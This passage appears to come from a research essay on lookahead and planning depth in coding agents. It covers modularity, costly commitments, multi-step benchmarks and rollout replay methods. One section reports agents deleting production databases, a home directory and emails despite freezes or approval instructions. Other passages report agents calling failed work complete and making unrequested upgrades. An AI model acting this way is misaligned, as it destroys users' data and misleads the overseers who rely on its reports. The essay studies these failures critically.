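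Someone also has to settle the interfaces before people can work on the modules independently. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark's *Design Rules* (2000) uses the term "design rules" for decisions that designers fix in advance and that all the modules must follow. Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak (2014), in *Hidden Structure*, find three common features in definitions of modularity: decisions within a module depend on one another, decisions in different modules are independent, and all modules depend on shared standards or design rules. The third feature makes the second possible, because designers can work on one module without considering the other when both follow the same rule.

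### A conditional bound on search

Suppose a program has n modules, each requiring d choices with A options per choice. If no module affects another and a programmer can test each one separately, she needs at most n × A^d tests. If she can test only the complete program, she may need A^(nd). Finishing one module at a time also means she never needs to look more than d choices ahead, instead of nd.

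Suppose a program has four modules, each with three choices and four options per choice. Each module then has 64 combinations, so the programmer needs at most 4 × 64 = 256 tests to check the modules separately, whereas the complete program has about 16.8 million combinations.

Now let some choices affect all four modules, as a data format might. If she knows which choices these are, she can fix them provisionally, search each module over its remaining choices, and repeat this for every setting of the shared choices. With c shared choices in total, of which c_i belong to module i, the number of module tests is at most

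$$A^c \sum_{i=1}^{n} A^{\,d-c_i}$$

If no module contains more than one shared choice, the small case gives:

| Shared choices | Most module tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 256 |
| 1 | 832 |
| 2 | 2,560 |
| 3 | 7,168 |
| 4 | 16,384 |

A few known dependencies therefore add only a small fraction of the tests needed to search all the modules together. Unknown dependencies add more. If she knows that two of the modules affect each other, but not how, she may have to search them as one, which takes up to 4,096 tests for the pair instead of 128.

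Shared choices also concentrate the depth in a few places. The programmer may have to work through all four modules to check whether a shared choice is right, while a choice that affects only one module requires no lookahead beyond it. The average depth could be low even though one choice determines whether the program can work at all.

A design rule settles a shared choice before the search starts. Settling one such choice cuts the maximum from 832 tests to 208. But if the rule is wrong, the programmer can try all 208 combinations without finding one that works.

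### Measurements of real code

Whether the bound is useful depends on how many connections cross module boundaries in real programs. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak measured this in a 2012 study using design structure matrices, which are square tables with one row and one column for every file. A mark in row A and column B means that file A calls a function in file B, so a change to B might require a change to A.

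The propagation cost is the average share of files that a change to one file could affect, directly or indirectly, counting the file itself. In one of their small examples, file A calls B and C, B calls D, C calls E, and E calls F. A change to F could affect E, then C, then A. The propagation cost is 15 out of 36 possible pairs, or 42%, even though there are only five direct connections.

MacCormack and colleagues compared programs of similar function from open-source communities and from commercial firms or other small, dedicated teams:

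| Type of program | Open-source community | Propagation cost | Firm or small team | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial management | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux 2.1.32 | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% |
| Operating system | Linux 2.6.8 | 7.2% | XNU | 24.8% |
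| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% |

The community-built program had the lower propagation cost in every pair. MacCormack and colleagues attribute this to scattered contributors needing parts they can change separately, while colleagues in one office can discuss how the parts connect. The sample was small, covering five types of program, and included only programs whose source code the researchers could obtain. But the differences are large enough to show that a program's function does not determine its structure. Adding the same feature could require an agent to consider far more of the code in one word processor than in another.

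The number of direct connections is a poor guide to how far a change can spread. Gnumeric had a slightly higher density of direct connections than StarCalc but less than half the propagation cost, because its connections were arranged differently.

Even the lower figures are large in absolute terms. A change to an average file in Solaris could affect over 2,400 others. If programmers had to consider that many files before each edit, ordinary maintenance would be nearly impossible.

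Propagation cost measures possible effects, however, and most edits have far fewer. A programmer who makes a function faster without changing its results does not need to change any of the files that call it. The measure counts a call through a reliable interface the same as a call that depends on hidden details, so it cannot measure how well information hiding works. It can also miss dependencies, such as the one between two files that read and write the same data format but do not call each other's functions.

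Baldwin and colleagues searched 1,286 releases of 17 programs for a more specific obstacle, groups of files in which every file depends, directly or indirectly, on every other. Designers can't settle such files in a fixed order, because a change to one may require a change to another that then affects the first. In 67% of the releases, one such group was large relative to the program and clearly bigger than any other. The largest group contained 9% of the files in the median release, with a range of 1% to 75%.

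These groups often did not match the folders programmers had sorted the files into. In one version of Linux, the largest group had 118 files spread over eight of the ten top-level folders. Neither the folder structure nor summary statistics such as the number of files reliably revealed a dominant group. An agent that treated each folder as a separate module could miss the connections that matter most.

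Designers can reduce the problem later. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006) used design structure matrices to compare Linux with the web browser Mozilla, which its developers redesigned in 1998 to make it more modular. The redesign cut Mozilla's largest group of mutually dependent files from 680 to 223, or from 29% of the program to 15%.

### When the division is wrong

Suppose two modules exchange data. The program scores 60 if both use the old format, 100 if both use the new one, and zero if their formats differ. A programmer who improves one module at a time will never leave the old format, because changing either module alone reduces the score to zero. To reach 100, she has to consider both changes together, which the division into modules discourages.

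In 2005, Luigi Marengo and Giovanni Dosi found this kind of lock-in when they simulated organizations that divide a problem among several units. Finer divisions made the search faster, but when interdependent elements were assigned to different units, the organization could settle on an inferior solution and never try the best one.

In *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (2004), Sendil Ethiraj and Daniel Levinthal simulated the effects of dividing a system into too few or too many modules. Search settled early on inferior designs when there were too few modules, and could cycle without improving when there were too many. They found the second problem more serious. In the two-format example, two teams whose modules use different formats could each switch at the same moment to match the other. The formats would still differ, and the teams could repeat the exchange forever. A single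 agent that edits one module at a time avoids this, but several agents working in parallel might not.

These models show that a series of locally good steps can fail even when every module has accurate feedback. They use abstract problems, so they don't measure how often real programs are badly divided.

### Many files and many dependencies

The number of files in a change is a poor measure of how many dependencies an agent has to consider. Every model Kwa and colleagues tested failed a task that involved editing comments in ten files. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so no edit could have broken another file. The difficulty must have come from something other than tracing consequences between modules.

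SlopCodeBench comes closer to testing dependencies, because an agent that scatters Python-specific code through a search tool must work around that code whenever it adds another language. But the later stages may be harder regardless of the earlier code. A cleaner experiment would compare how agents handle edits of the same size and difficulty in interdependent and independent files.

### Choosing the modules

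The bound assumes the modules are already chosen, but choosing them may be the deepest choice in the project. There are 15,400 ways to divide the 12 choices of the small case into four modules of three, while searching inside the right modules takes at most 256 tests. A programmer who had no idea how to divide the program could therefore face a much larger problem before she began that search. Saltzer similarly objects to Simon that the correct hierarchy can be very hard to find among thousands of wrong ones that seem equally plausible.

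As Saltzer reads him, Simon claims that complex systems evolve towards hierarchy because other kinds do not survive, so his argument does not depend on anyone finding the hierarchy by foresight. Saltzer adds that new computer systems often start without much hierarchy. File systems and network names, for example, were originally flat, and designers added levels later. He also connects the search for the right hierarchy with the software engineer Fred Brooks's advice to plan to throw one version away. The choice is still deep in such cases, but people make it by discarding versions and learning from years of experience instead of by looking far ahead.

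Experienced engineers can reuse what others have learned about dividing software into modules. Someone building an online shop doesn't compare thousands of possible divisions, because separating payments from the product catalogue is standard practice. A language model trained on many programs can draw on the same conventions. These conventions should help least with new kinds of software, where nobody yet knows which decisions depend on one another.

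Benchmark tasks often use software that is already divided into modules. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the agent repairs an existing open-source program whose maintainers chose its modules and interfaces. An agent that fixes such a program without planning far ahead benefits from this design work, which is not part of the measured task. Its success is good evidence that repairs within an established structure can require little planning depth, but does little to show that the agent could have designed the structure itself.

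## Commitments that are costly to reverse

A commitment is a choice that takes more work to undo than it would have taken to foresee its effects. For example, an engineer who renames a column in a shared database without first spending five minutes searching for the programs that read it may spend a day repairing them.

Whether it pays to look ahead also depends on how often the first choice is wrong. Let q be the probability that it is wrong, U the cost of undoing it, F the cost of looking ahead, and r the share of wrong choices that looking ahead would catch. Acting at once costs qU on average. Looking ahead costs F, plus (1 − r)qU for the mistakes it misses. It therefore pays when

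$$F < r\,q\,U$$

Looking ahead is worthwhile only if rqU is greater than F. Because r and q are at most 1, U, the time needed to undo the choice, must be larger than F, the time needed to look ahead. Lookahead is therefore worthwhile only for commitments, and only for some of them. If the first choice is wrong one time in five and looking ahead catches 80% of mistakes, rq is 0.16, so undoing the choice must take more than about six times as long as looking ahead. Half an hour of study is then worthwhile only if a mistake would take more than about three hours to fix.

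The cost U includes redoing any work that depends on the choice, so U usually grows until someone notices the mistake. If nobody can undo the choice, U is the value of what is lost.

### A software commitment: the time of an order

Suppose an engineer building an online shop records the time of each order as local clock time, without a time zone. In the first week, only one file reads this field, and adding the zone would take ten minutes. A year later, the shop sells in four countries, 40 files read the field, and partner companies download orders through a public interface whose documentation specifies the old format. To correct the field, she has to edit the files, convert the stored records and support both formats until every partner has switched, which might take 100 hours. Some records can't be corrected, because one hour occurs twice when the clocks go back in autumn, and the record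 does not show which of the two a customer ordered in.

With rq at 0.16, half an hour of thought saves an average of 16 hours if the mistake would surface after a year, but less than two minutes if it would surface in the first week. The engineer makes the same choice in both cases, but it becomes a commitment when code, data and outside companies come to depend on it before anyone notices the problem.

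As with the data-format job, the decision depth depends on the engineer's experience. An engineer who knows the problem from earlier programs stores the time in UTC along with the time zone.

### A research commitment: one long training run

In RE-Bench's Scaling Law Experiment, as Kwa and colleagues describe it, the participant chooses the size of a language model and the number of training steps for a run of 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. Because the total is fixed, a larger model can be trained for fewer steps. The participant cannot test these choices at full size and can experiment only with runs of less than 10^16 operations, at least 50 times smaller. The score combines the loss achieved with the chosen settings, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, with the error in the participant's forecast of that loss.

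A researcher who pays for her own computing can apply the same condition to small pilot runs. Ten pilots of this size cost at most a fifth of the full run. If a failed full run has to be repeated, the pilots save money on average when they prevent a failure more than one time in five. If the budget does not allow a second attempt, U is the value of the whole project, and the pilots may be worth far more.

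The best settings for a small pilot run may not be the best for a large run, so the researcher still has to predict how they change with scale. But starting the full run is a single action, so she needs to forecast one result accurately rather than compare long sequences of actions.

Researchers can also use up a held-out test set, which is data kept aside for a final check. Suppose a researcher tries 20 models on 1,000 test questions, and each model's true accuracy is 70%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 2.7 points too high on average. Even if she restores every file, she needs new questions to get an unbiased score for the model she picked, because she used the old ones to pick it.

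### The cost of architectural debt

Technical debt is software engineers' term for the extra work that results later from choices that favour quick delivery. In *The Dangers of Non-Self-Fixed Architecture Technical Debt*, Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi (2026) describe architectural debt, which comes from choices about technology, design patterns or how to divide a system into parts. They consider it often more work to fix than a local flaw in the code because it spreads through the dependencies between parts.

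*Long-Term Evaluation of Technical Debt in Open-Source Software* (2020) cites a ten-month study in which 43 developers submitted more than 470 reports. They wasted 23% of their time on technical debt in general, mostly on extra testing, analysing code and restructuring it. Existing debt and time pressure also forced them to take on more debt.

This figure covers every kind of technical debt, so the architectural share is unknown. It also doesn't show that more foresight would have saved time. A team may be right to take a shortcut that releases a product six months earlier, even if it creates extra work later. Architectural choices can also be revised. *A Longitudinal Study of Identifying and Paying Down Architectural Debt* (2018) follows Brightsquid, a healthcare communications company that measured the debt in its product, reduced it and measured the improvement.

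### Agents that build on their own code

Several 2026 benchmarks test whether agents' early choices hamper their later work. Among them, *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) has the largest steps, with 69 tasks divided into 574 steps. Each step is a complete engineering request with a budget of two to four hours, and the agent starts from the code it had at the end of the previous step. One task begins with a Java program that runs version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and continues through later versions to 5.5. Version 5.3 introduces a separate integer type, which changes the results of some calculations. An agent whose program assumed a single number type throughout would have to revise much of it.

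Zeng and colleagues ran nine models four times on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing every step in 18.5% of its runs and 56.8% of steps overall. GPT-6 Astra passed every step in 6.9% of its runs, and Grok 4.7, the weakest, in 1.4%. Across all nine models, the share of runs that had passed every step so far fell from 34.9% in the first fifth of a task to 9.0% in the last. This share can only fall, because a run that fails a step is excluded from then on. The share of individual steps passed fell less, from 40.7% to 27.8%.

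Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step, but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Inherited mistakes may explain much of this gap, because most steps are graded partly on whether earlier features still work. But strong models and easy tasks also account for most of the passed steps, which would produce a gap even if no step affected the next. Separating these explanations would require also running each step from a correct reference solution, which Zeng and colleagues leave for future work. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), the newer name of EvoClaw, includes runs that start from the project's own code for comparison.

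*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers the most informative comparison. It uses 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempted each second and third change twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from its own earlier code, with the same instructions and hidden tests. Five coding systems, each run with two models (GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

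Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often from their own code. The gap was 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third. When the features from earlier changes also had to keep working, it grew to 14.0 points, but almost all of this came from code that was already faulty:

| Agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
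|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Part of the gap in the first row comes from the scoring, because an agent fails unless it also repairs the old fault, which it wasn't asked to do. But old faults also lowered success on the new task alone by 7.6 points. In one project, an agent's first change split text into lines incorrectly. The agent reused that logic in the next task and failed, although it solved the same task when it started from the developers' code.

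When the agent's code passed all earlier tests, it was as good a starting point as the developers' code (a difference of 2.3 points in its favour, 95% interval −0.9 to 5.5). If shortsighted design had been the main problem, agents should have done worse starting from their own code even when it worked. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents should check that earlier tests still pass before they finish. However, the tests in the experiment were hidden, so the agents would have had to write their own equivalents.

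The comparison covers short sequences of changes in small projects. The median project had 1,744 lines of Python, the median developer change altered 17 lines, and no sequence had more than three changes. A choice like the format of the order time might not cause trouble until much later.

SlopCodeBench, which has up to eight stages per problem, offers some support for the same conclusion. Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.02) between how concentrated a program's complexity was and the pass rate at the next stage. The correlation with the next stage's cost was also weak (0.17), though the average cost per stage more than doubled from first to last. Tangled code may therefore make an agent's work more expensive before it causes failures.

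Many failures in the longer tasks of Zeng and colleagues also look like failures to check. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the work as complete and named no problem, and only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. In one task, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a software library from version 2.0 to 5.1 without being asked, which changed how the program handled two web requests. In another run of the same task, the agent showed no more foresight and made the same upgrade, but it then compared the result with the original program, noticed the difference and reversed the upgrade while that was still easy to do.

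### Tasks in which every probe costs something

Trial and error is harder to rely on when each trial uses up part of a limited supply. This was the case in two METR tasks, which Kwa and colleagues call "blackbox" and "symbolic regression". Both required agents to guess a hidden function, and both were among the hardest tasks for their length.

An agent can sometimes choose resource-intensive probes well without looking far ahead. Suppose a program hides a whole number between 1 and 1,000 and reveals only whether a guess is too low. Trying the numbers in order takes about 500 probes on average, while always splitting the remaining range in half takes at most ten. To split the range, the agent has to consider only what the next answer would rule out, so one step of lookahead is enough if the agent values information correctly.

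Sometimes a probe is useful only in combination with a later one. A researcher who wants to know whether a change improves a training script, and has enough compute for two runs, needs one run with the change and one without. Either run alone reveals almost nothing about the change, so if she judged each run by what it would reveal immediately, she would see no reason to start. She has to consider both runs together, or know that running a baseline is standard practice.

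Kwa and colleagues attribute the agents' difficulty to the lack of clear feedback. They do not report success rates for the two tasks or distinguish choosing probes badly from misjudging the final answer. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and few HCAST tasks involve a limited resource. Two tasks are weak evidence that agents plan badly, though they show that agents struggled when they could not test their ideas freely.

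### Deployed agents that deleted data

Outside benchmarks, an agent can cause permanent damage with one command. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) relays a practitioner's report from spring 2026 in which an agent needed only nine seconds to wipe out a production database. Nobody could restore the backups, since the credentials for the database worked on them too. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) relays another report, in which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol got a folder's location wrong and deleted the user's home directory. Both works rely on published accounts rather than their own investigations.

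In both deletions, the damage came from the next command, so one step of lookahead would have been enough if the agent had correctly predicted that command's effect. An irreversible action can therefore have a decision depth of one. METR's label for tasks that are hard to reset is of little help here because it disregards damage from obviously bad actions.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving agents. In 25, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong folder, recipient or amount. In another 27, it took a high-impact action for which a human process would have required confirmation or a limit. Only 72 of the 199 caused harm in actual use, and most of the others came from researchers' demonstrations or company evaluations. The counts show that such mistakes recur, but they don't measure how often agents make them.

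Telling an agent to ask first is not a reliable safeguard. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a production database in July 2025, despite a freeze on changes and repeated instructions not to make any. In another incident, an assistant built on the OpenClaw agent software deleted more than 200 emails belonging to a safety director at Meta. She had told it to wait for her approval, and she believed the assistant lost that instruction when it summarised a long conversation to save space.

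A program around the agent can enforce approval even if the agent forgets the instruction to ask for it, but the program must recognise the dangerous action. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* notes that if an agent deletes emails through a general command line, an approval check may detect only that an unapproved command ran, not which emails it deleted.

### Cheaper substitutes for lookahead

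Several methods take less effort than comparing sequences of steps in advance, and each reduces the expected loss by changing one term in the condition. Following known good practice lowers q, the chance of a wrong first choice. Keeping options open lowers U. For example, if all 40 files in the online shop get the order time from one function, the engineer may have to change only that function. Prototypes and pilot runs lower F by replacing a laborious prediction with a small trial. Asking someone who already knows the answer also lowers F.

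These methods would have handled most of the cases, at least in part:

| Case | Cheaper substitute | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Time of an order | Known practice: record the time zone | Little |
| Format promised to partners | Keeping options open: numbered versions of the interface | Supporting old versions |
| Large training run | Small pilot runs | Predicting the effect of scale |
| Held-out test set | Known practice: compare models on separate data | Little |
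| Agent's faulty earlier code | Tests of earlier features before continuing | Faults that no test covers |
| Hidden function | Known practice: standard ways of choosing probes | Planning probes for unfamiliar functions |
| Production database | Enforced approval and separately protected backups | Approval given by mistake |
| Home directory | Displaying the folder's location before deleting it | Little |

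The large training run and the hidden function still require the most foresight. The table relies on hindsight, though, because the right precaution is easy to name once the problem is known. Even when a substitute for foresight is available, people may not use it, or it may not be enough. Good practice for software architecture existed long before the 43 developers lost nearly a quarter of their time to technical debt.

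An agent also has to recognise which of its actions need a precaution. If it asked for approval before each of 200 actions, and each answer took two minutes, someone would spend nearly seven hours answering. Before deleting something, it usually needs to check only that it has the right target and that a backup exists. Before choosing a data format or a public interface, it has to judge how much other people will build on the choice, which may not be clear from the current code.

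## Measuring which steps matter by replaying agent runs

A finished run doesn't reveal which of its actions decided the result. To find out, a researcher can return to one step, change the action there and let the agent finish the task again:

1. Record a run, and save the files, the running environment and the conversation at each step.
2. Restore the state at step t, and collect several possible actions, including the original one.
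3. Take one of these actions and let the agent play on to the end. Do this m times for each action.
4. Compare the success rates.

The success rate after an action estimates its Q-value, with the agent's own later behaviour as the base policy:

$$\hat Q(s_t, a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_i$$

Here R_i is 1 if rollout i passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose 18 of 20 rollouts pass after the agent edits one file, but only 6 of 20 pass after it edits another. The choice of file is then a pivotal step. If the counts were 12 and 13, the choice would make little difference to this agent's pass rate. The original action needs its own rollouts because the recorded run is only one sample. An agent that passes seven out of ten rollouts from a step may still have failed the recorded run.

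### Criticality in question-answering runs

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, measured the importance of steps for an agent that answers factual questions by searching for documents and reading them. They define the criticality of a state as the standard deviation of the outcome when only the action at that state varies:

$$C(s_t) = \operatorname{std}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)}\big[R(\tau_{s_t,a'})\big]$$

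The model samples an action a′ at state s_t and then always writes its most likely next token, which produces the run τ. If half the sampled actions lead to a correct answer and half to a wrong one, the criticality is 0.5, the highest possible value for a pass/fail score. It is 0.3 if the split is 90 to 10, and zero if every action gives the same result.

The researchers tested 294 states from 70 questions. In over half of the states, resampling the action had almost no effect on the outcome. In about 10%, the standard deviation of the outcome was above 0.4, which on a pass/fail score means that between 20% and 80% of the sampled actions led to success. Choosing search terms or a web page tended to matter more than summarising a page or writing the answer, and the first few states tended to matter more than later ones.

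This is direct evidence that some steps in a run matter more than others. But the runs averaged only 4.2 states per question, so we can't infer from them what share of steps is pivotal in a software task with hundreds of actions. The method may also overstate some differences between actions, because each sampled action gets only one continuation. Two wordings of the same search could lead to different answers by luck, and the formula would count that as an effect of the choice of action.

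Steps with low criticality can still cause frequent failures. The agent that is 99% reliable at each step and fails after any mistake passes a 69-step task only about half the time, even though no step has a criticality above about 0.1.

Criticality also depends on how much the model's own choices vary. If a model picks the wrong data format every time, resampling never produces the right one, and the criticality is zero. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, tried a measure that can catch such confident mistakes, because it uses runs by a more capable expert. From each step of an expert's run, they let a weaker agent play to the end N times and averaged the final rewards to get an estimated value. They marked a step as critical when the change in this value exceeded 0.1:

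$$\hat V_{t+1} - \hat V_t > 0.1$$

When the same action in the same state always has the same result, this difference estimates how much better the expert's action is than the agent's average choice. If the expert picks the right format and the agent almost never would, the value rises sharply.

The estimates were rough because each came from only five rollouts. On a pass/fail task, five rollouts can produce only multiples of 0.2, so any change exceeds the threshold. If the true chance of success were 50% both before and after a step, the two estimates would still differ about three times in four. In practice, the estimates were often zero at early steps and one at later steps, so the rule marked few steps as critical.

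Chen and colleagues used this rule only as a side check on two simple tasks. In their main method, GPT-4o reads a run and labels at most 30% of its steps as critical. On a grid-world game, agents scored 78.6 when trained on the steps chosen with rollouts and 78.9 when trained on those chosen by GPT-4o. On weather queries, they scored 60 with either method. But similar scores don't show that the two methods picked the same steps.

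### Replayed runs of software agents

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, applied replay to software agents in order to train them. They took runs by a model with 14 billion parameters, restored up to four steps in each, sampled a different action and let the model finish. The original action then received this score:

$$\hat A_t = R(\tau) - R(\tilde\tau_t)$$

Here τ is the original run and τ̃_t is the branch from step t. The score is 1 if only the original run passed, −1 if only the branch passed, and 0 if both passed or both failed.

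A single score is weak evidence of how much its step matters. If both actions have a 50% chance of success, the two runs will still have different results half the time. The average score over many branches from the same step would converge on the difference between the original action's Q-value and the average Q-value of the alternatives. Training also averages over many steps, with up to about 96,000 branches in the main experiment.

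A model trained with these scores solved 41.7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.7% for a model trained for the same time on the same hardware using only the results of whole runs. A shorter experiment tested whether the benefit came simply from finding more successful runs. Training on the better of the original run and its branches gave 34.4%, while using the difference between them to score the action gave 36.2%. The improvement shows that outcomes depend on individual steps enough for a model to learn from them, but not what share of steps is pivotal.

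Researchers can also look for important steps by comparing existing runs. *TraceGraph* (Nian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 7,329 recorded runs by five models on 427 tasks. For each task, it combines all the models' runs into one map by grouping steps with similar tools, commands, files and results. It marks regions with unusually successful runs as productive cores and those with unusually unsuccessful runs as traps. Each run gets three labels: whether it reached a core (Access), whether it entered a trap (Trap exposure), and whether it went from a trap to a core (Repair).

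On SWE-bench, Repair was 11 percentage points more common in successful runs than in failed ones, the largest gap among the five sets of tasks. On τ²-bench, where agents use a company's software under its rules, successful runs were 40 points less likely than failed ones to have entered a trap. These results fit the idea that software agents can often recover from a bad step, while some actions in customer accounts are harder to undo. But the researchers used the outcomes of the same runs to identify the cores and traps, so the method itself creates some association with success. A region may also look like a trap because weak models enter it, even if entering it does no harm. Two annotators examined 50 trap regions and judged 36% to be exploration.

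A separate experiment tested whether the maps could help agents during a run. A detector monitored three other models on SWE-bench Verified and stopped them when they reached states that resembled known traps. The researchers saved each state and continued from it in different ways. Agents that continued unchanged still solved 40.4% of these issues. More random sampling raised this to 43.5%, and a note asking the agent to re-examine the evidence raised it to 42.9%, though the second gain could be due to chance. These rates are averages over 616 stopping points, so they do not measure the value of any single step, and they compare ways of continuing rather than alternative actions at the same step.

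### Pivotal steps are not always deep

Replay finds steps that change the outcome, but an agent may be able to choose correctly at such a step without looking ahead. Li and colleagues describe an agent that fixed the validation of a parameter but made a typo in an error message. A hidden test compared the message with the correct text, so the run failed. A branch with almost the same edit but no typo passed. The edit decided the outcome, but the agent could have found the mistake by rereading one line.

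In another case, an agent fixing a numerical precision problem opened the test file at its third step, found the relevant tolerance and passed. In the branch, it opened the documentation instead and failed. An agent that routinely reads the relevant tests first would choose correctly without working out where either choice leads. Each choice was also continued only once, so we can't tell how often an agent that opened the documentation first would have opened the test file later.

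| Step | Effect of a wrong choice | What is enough to choose well |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of an error message | A test fails | Rereading the line |
| Which file to open first | The agent may miss a key fact | A habit of reading the tests |
| Which folder to delete | Permanent loss of data | Checking the folder's location |
| Data format for a day's work | Hours of rework | Tracing later uses, or experience with similar programs |

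Of these four, only the data format may require deep lookahead. If every option at a step is about equally good, the agent needs no lookahead. Deep steps that matter are therefore a subset of pivotal steps. The share of pivotal steps is an upper limit on the share of these deep steps, if the researcher has tried the right alternatives.

We can partly address this limit by having the agent choose among the options before anyone runs them. If it reliably picks the option with the highest success rate, explicit search would add nothing at that step. If it picks wrongly, the cause may be depth, missing knowledge, or carelessness, as with the typo. To separate these causes, we need to vary how far ahead the options are compared.

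### Estimating effective horizon with a language model

A researcher could estimate both parts of the effective horizon, the lookahead k and the number of rollouts m, for a language-model agent as follows:

1. Choose steps from recorded runs, including some at random so that the results represent the whole task.
2. Collect perhaps five candidate actions at each step from the base model, a stronger model and, if possible, a skilled person.
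3. Play many rollouts from each action with the base model, and find the action with the highest success rate.
4. Repeat the rollouts with the stronger model. If the base model's best action also leads here, or comes within a chosen margin such as five percentage points, k = 1 is enough at this step.
5. Otherwise, use the base model to compare sequences of two actions, then three, and so on. Each time, keep the first action of the best sequence. Stop when this action no longer changes and also does well under the stronger model.
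6. Draw smaller samples from the rollouts to find the smallest m that still picks a good action reliably.

The check against a stronger model is needed because a choice can stay the same at several depths and still be wrong, as on the three-digit lock with a tempting false digit. The stronger model can also be wrong, so if the two models never agree, the researcher should report the step as unresolved rather than assign it a large k.

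Reporting k without m could be misleading. Suppose that, with five candidates per action, one step of lookahead (k = 1) finds the right choice with m = 400 rollouts per candidate, and two steps (k = 2) find it with m = 20 rollouts per sequence. The one-step search takes 5 × 400 = 2,000 rollouts, and the two-step search takes 25 × 20 = 500. A report that gave only k = 1 would omit the fact that looking two steps ahead takes a quarter as many rollouts.

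Researchers also need to report what counts as one action, because results for different tasks are comparable only if the definition is the same. If each command is an action, the effect of choosing a data format might appear only after 40 commands, and five options for each would give about 10^28 sequences. If an action is a larger piece of work, such as "build the storage module", the same choice may need only two or three steps of lookahead.

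Laidlaw and colleagues' measure requires one k and one m that work throughout the task, so a single hard step can determine the result. For agents, reporting k and m for each tested step would be more informative. A task with one step at k = 4 and 99 steps at k = 1 is very different from a task with k = 4 at every step, although both have the same maximum k.

### What the rollouts cost

The number of rollouts depends mainly on how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. Suppose she wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For two success rates near 50% that differ by d, the number of rollouts per action is approximately

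$$m = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.25 + 0.25)}{d^2} = \frac{3.92}{d^2}$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution, and 0.25 is the variance of a pass/fail result at a success rate of 50%. Telling 50% from 60% therefore takes about 390 rollouts per action. With five actions at each of 100 steps, the totals are:

| Gap in success rate | Rollouts per action | Rollouts for the whole run |
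|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 25 | about 12,000 |
| 20 points | 98 | 49,000 |
| 10 points | 392 | 196,000 |
| 5 points | 1,568 | 784,000 |

A search through the whole run needs even more rollouts. Comparing the original action with four alternatives at every step takes 400 comparisons, and about 20 of them will show a difference by chance even if no step matters. A standard correction for these false positives raises the 390 rollouts to about 1,100.

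*SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports that ten runs by Gemini 2.5 Pro on an issue from SWE-bench Verified cost $1.52 in total on average, or about $0.15 per run. At that price, 196,000 complete runs would cost about $30,000. Branches are cheaper because they reuse the beginning of the original run. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a branch from a random step costs half as much as a full run on average, which would reduce the total to about $15,000 for one task. A task that takes people a full day would presumably cost far more per run than these mostly short repairs.

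Restoring states also takes computing time. In a timing test by Li and colleagues, creating the branches took 36 seconds per batch of 64 runs, and continuing them took 28 seconds. When the researchers quadrupled the compute for restoring and replaying within a fixed total, the advantage over ordinary training disappeared.

Deeper lookahead quickly becomes impractical. With five candidates and 392 rollouts per sequence, one decision takes 1,960 runs at k = 1, 9,800 at k = 2, 49,000 at k = 3 and 245,000 at k = 4, which is more than the whole 100-step task takes at k = 1. The number of rollouts needed per sequence may fall as k rises, because less is left to chance, but it would have to fall fivefold with each extra step to keep the total constant.

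A researcher can avoid most of the runs by testing in two stages. A first pass with 25 rollouts per action over all 100 steps takes 12,500 runs. A second pass with 392 rollouts per action on the ten steps with the largest gaps adds 19,600, for a total of about 32,000. The first pass would reliably find only large gaps, so this design is better for finding a few decisive choices than for giving a complete account of the run.

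### Cheaper signs of an important step

Shen and colleagues looked for a sign of criticality that requires no rollouts to the end. They chose action entropy, which is high when the model considers many different actions plausible. They sample N actions Y_i at a state and average how improbable the model finds them:

$$H(s_t) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(Y_i \mid s_t)$$

Each logarithm is an average per token, so that long actions don't score higher simply for being long.

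States with high criticality tended to have higher entropy. The reported Cliff's delta of 0.42 means that, ignoring ties, a randomly chosen high-criticality state has higher entropy than a randomly chosen lower-criticality state about 71% of the time. Part of this relation is automatic, since resampling can't change the outcome if the model always proposes the same action. Entropy is useful for deciding where to run rollouts, but the relation is too weak for it to replace them. In training, branching at high-entropy states gave an average score of 58.4, compared with 56.2 for branching at random.

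Li and colleagues combined entropy with the type of action, giving file edits the most weight and reading no weight. This weighting favours actions that change the program, but it could miss a decisive choice about which file to read, such as the one in their precision bug example.

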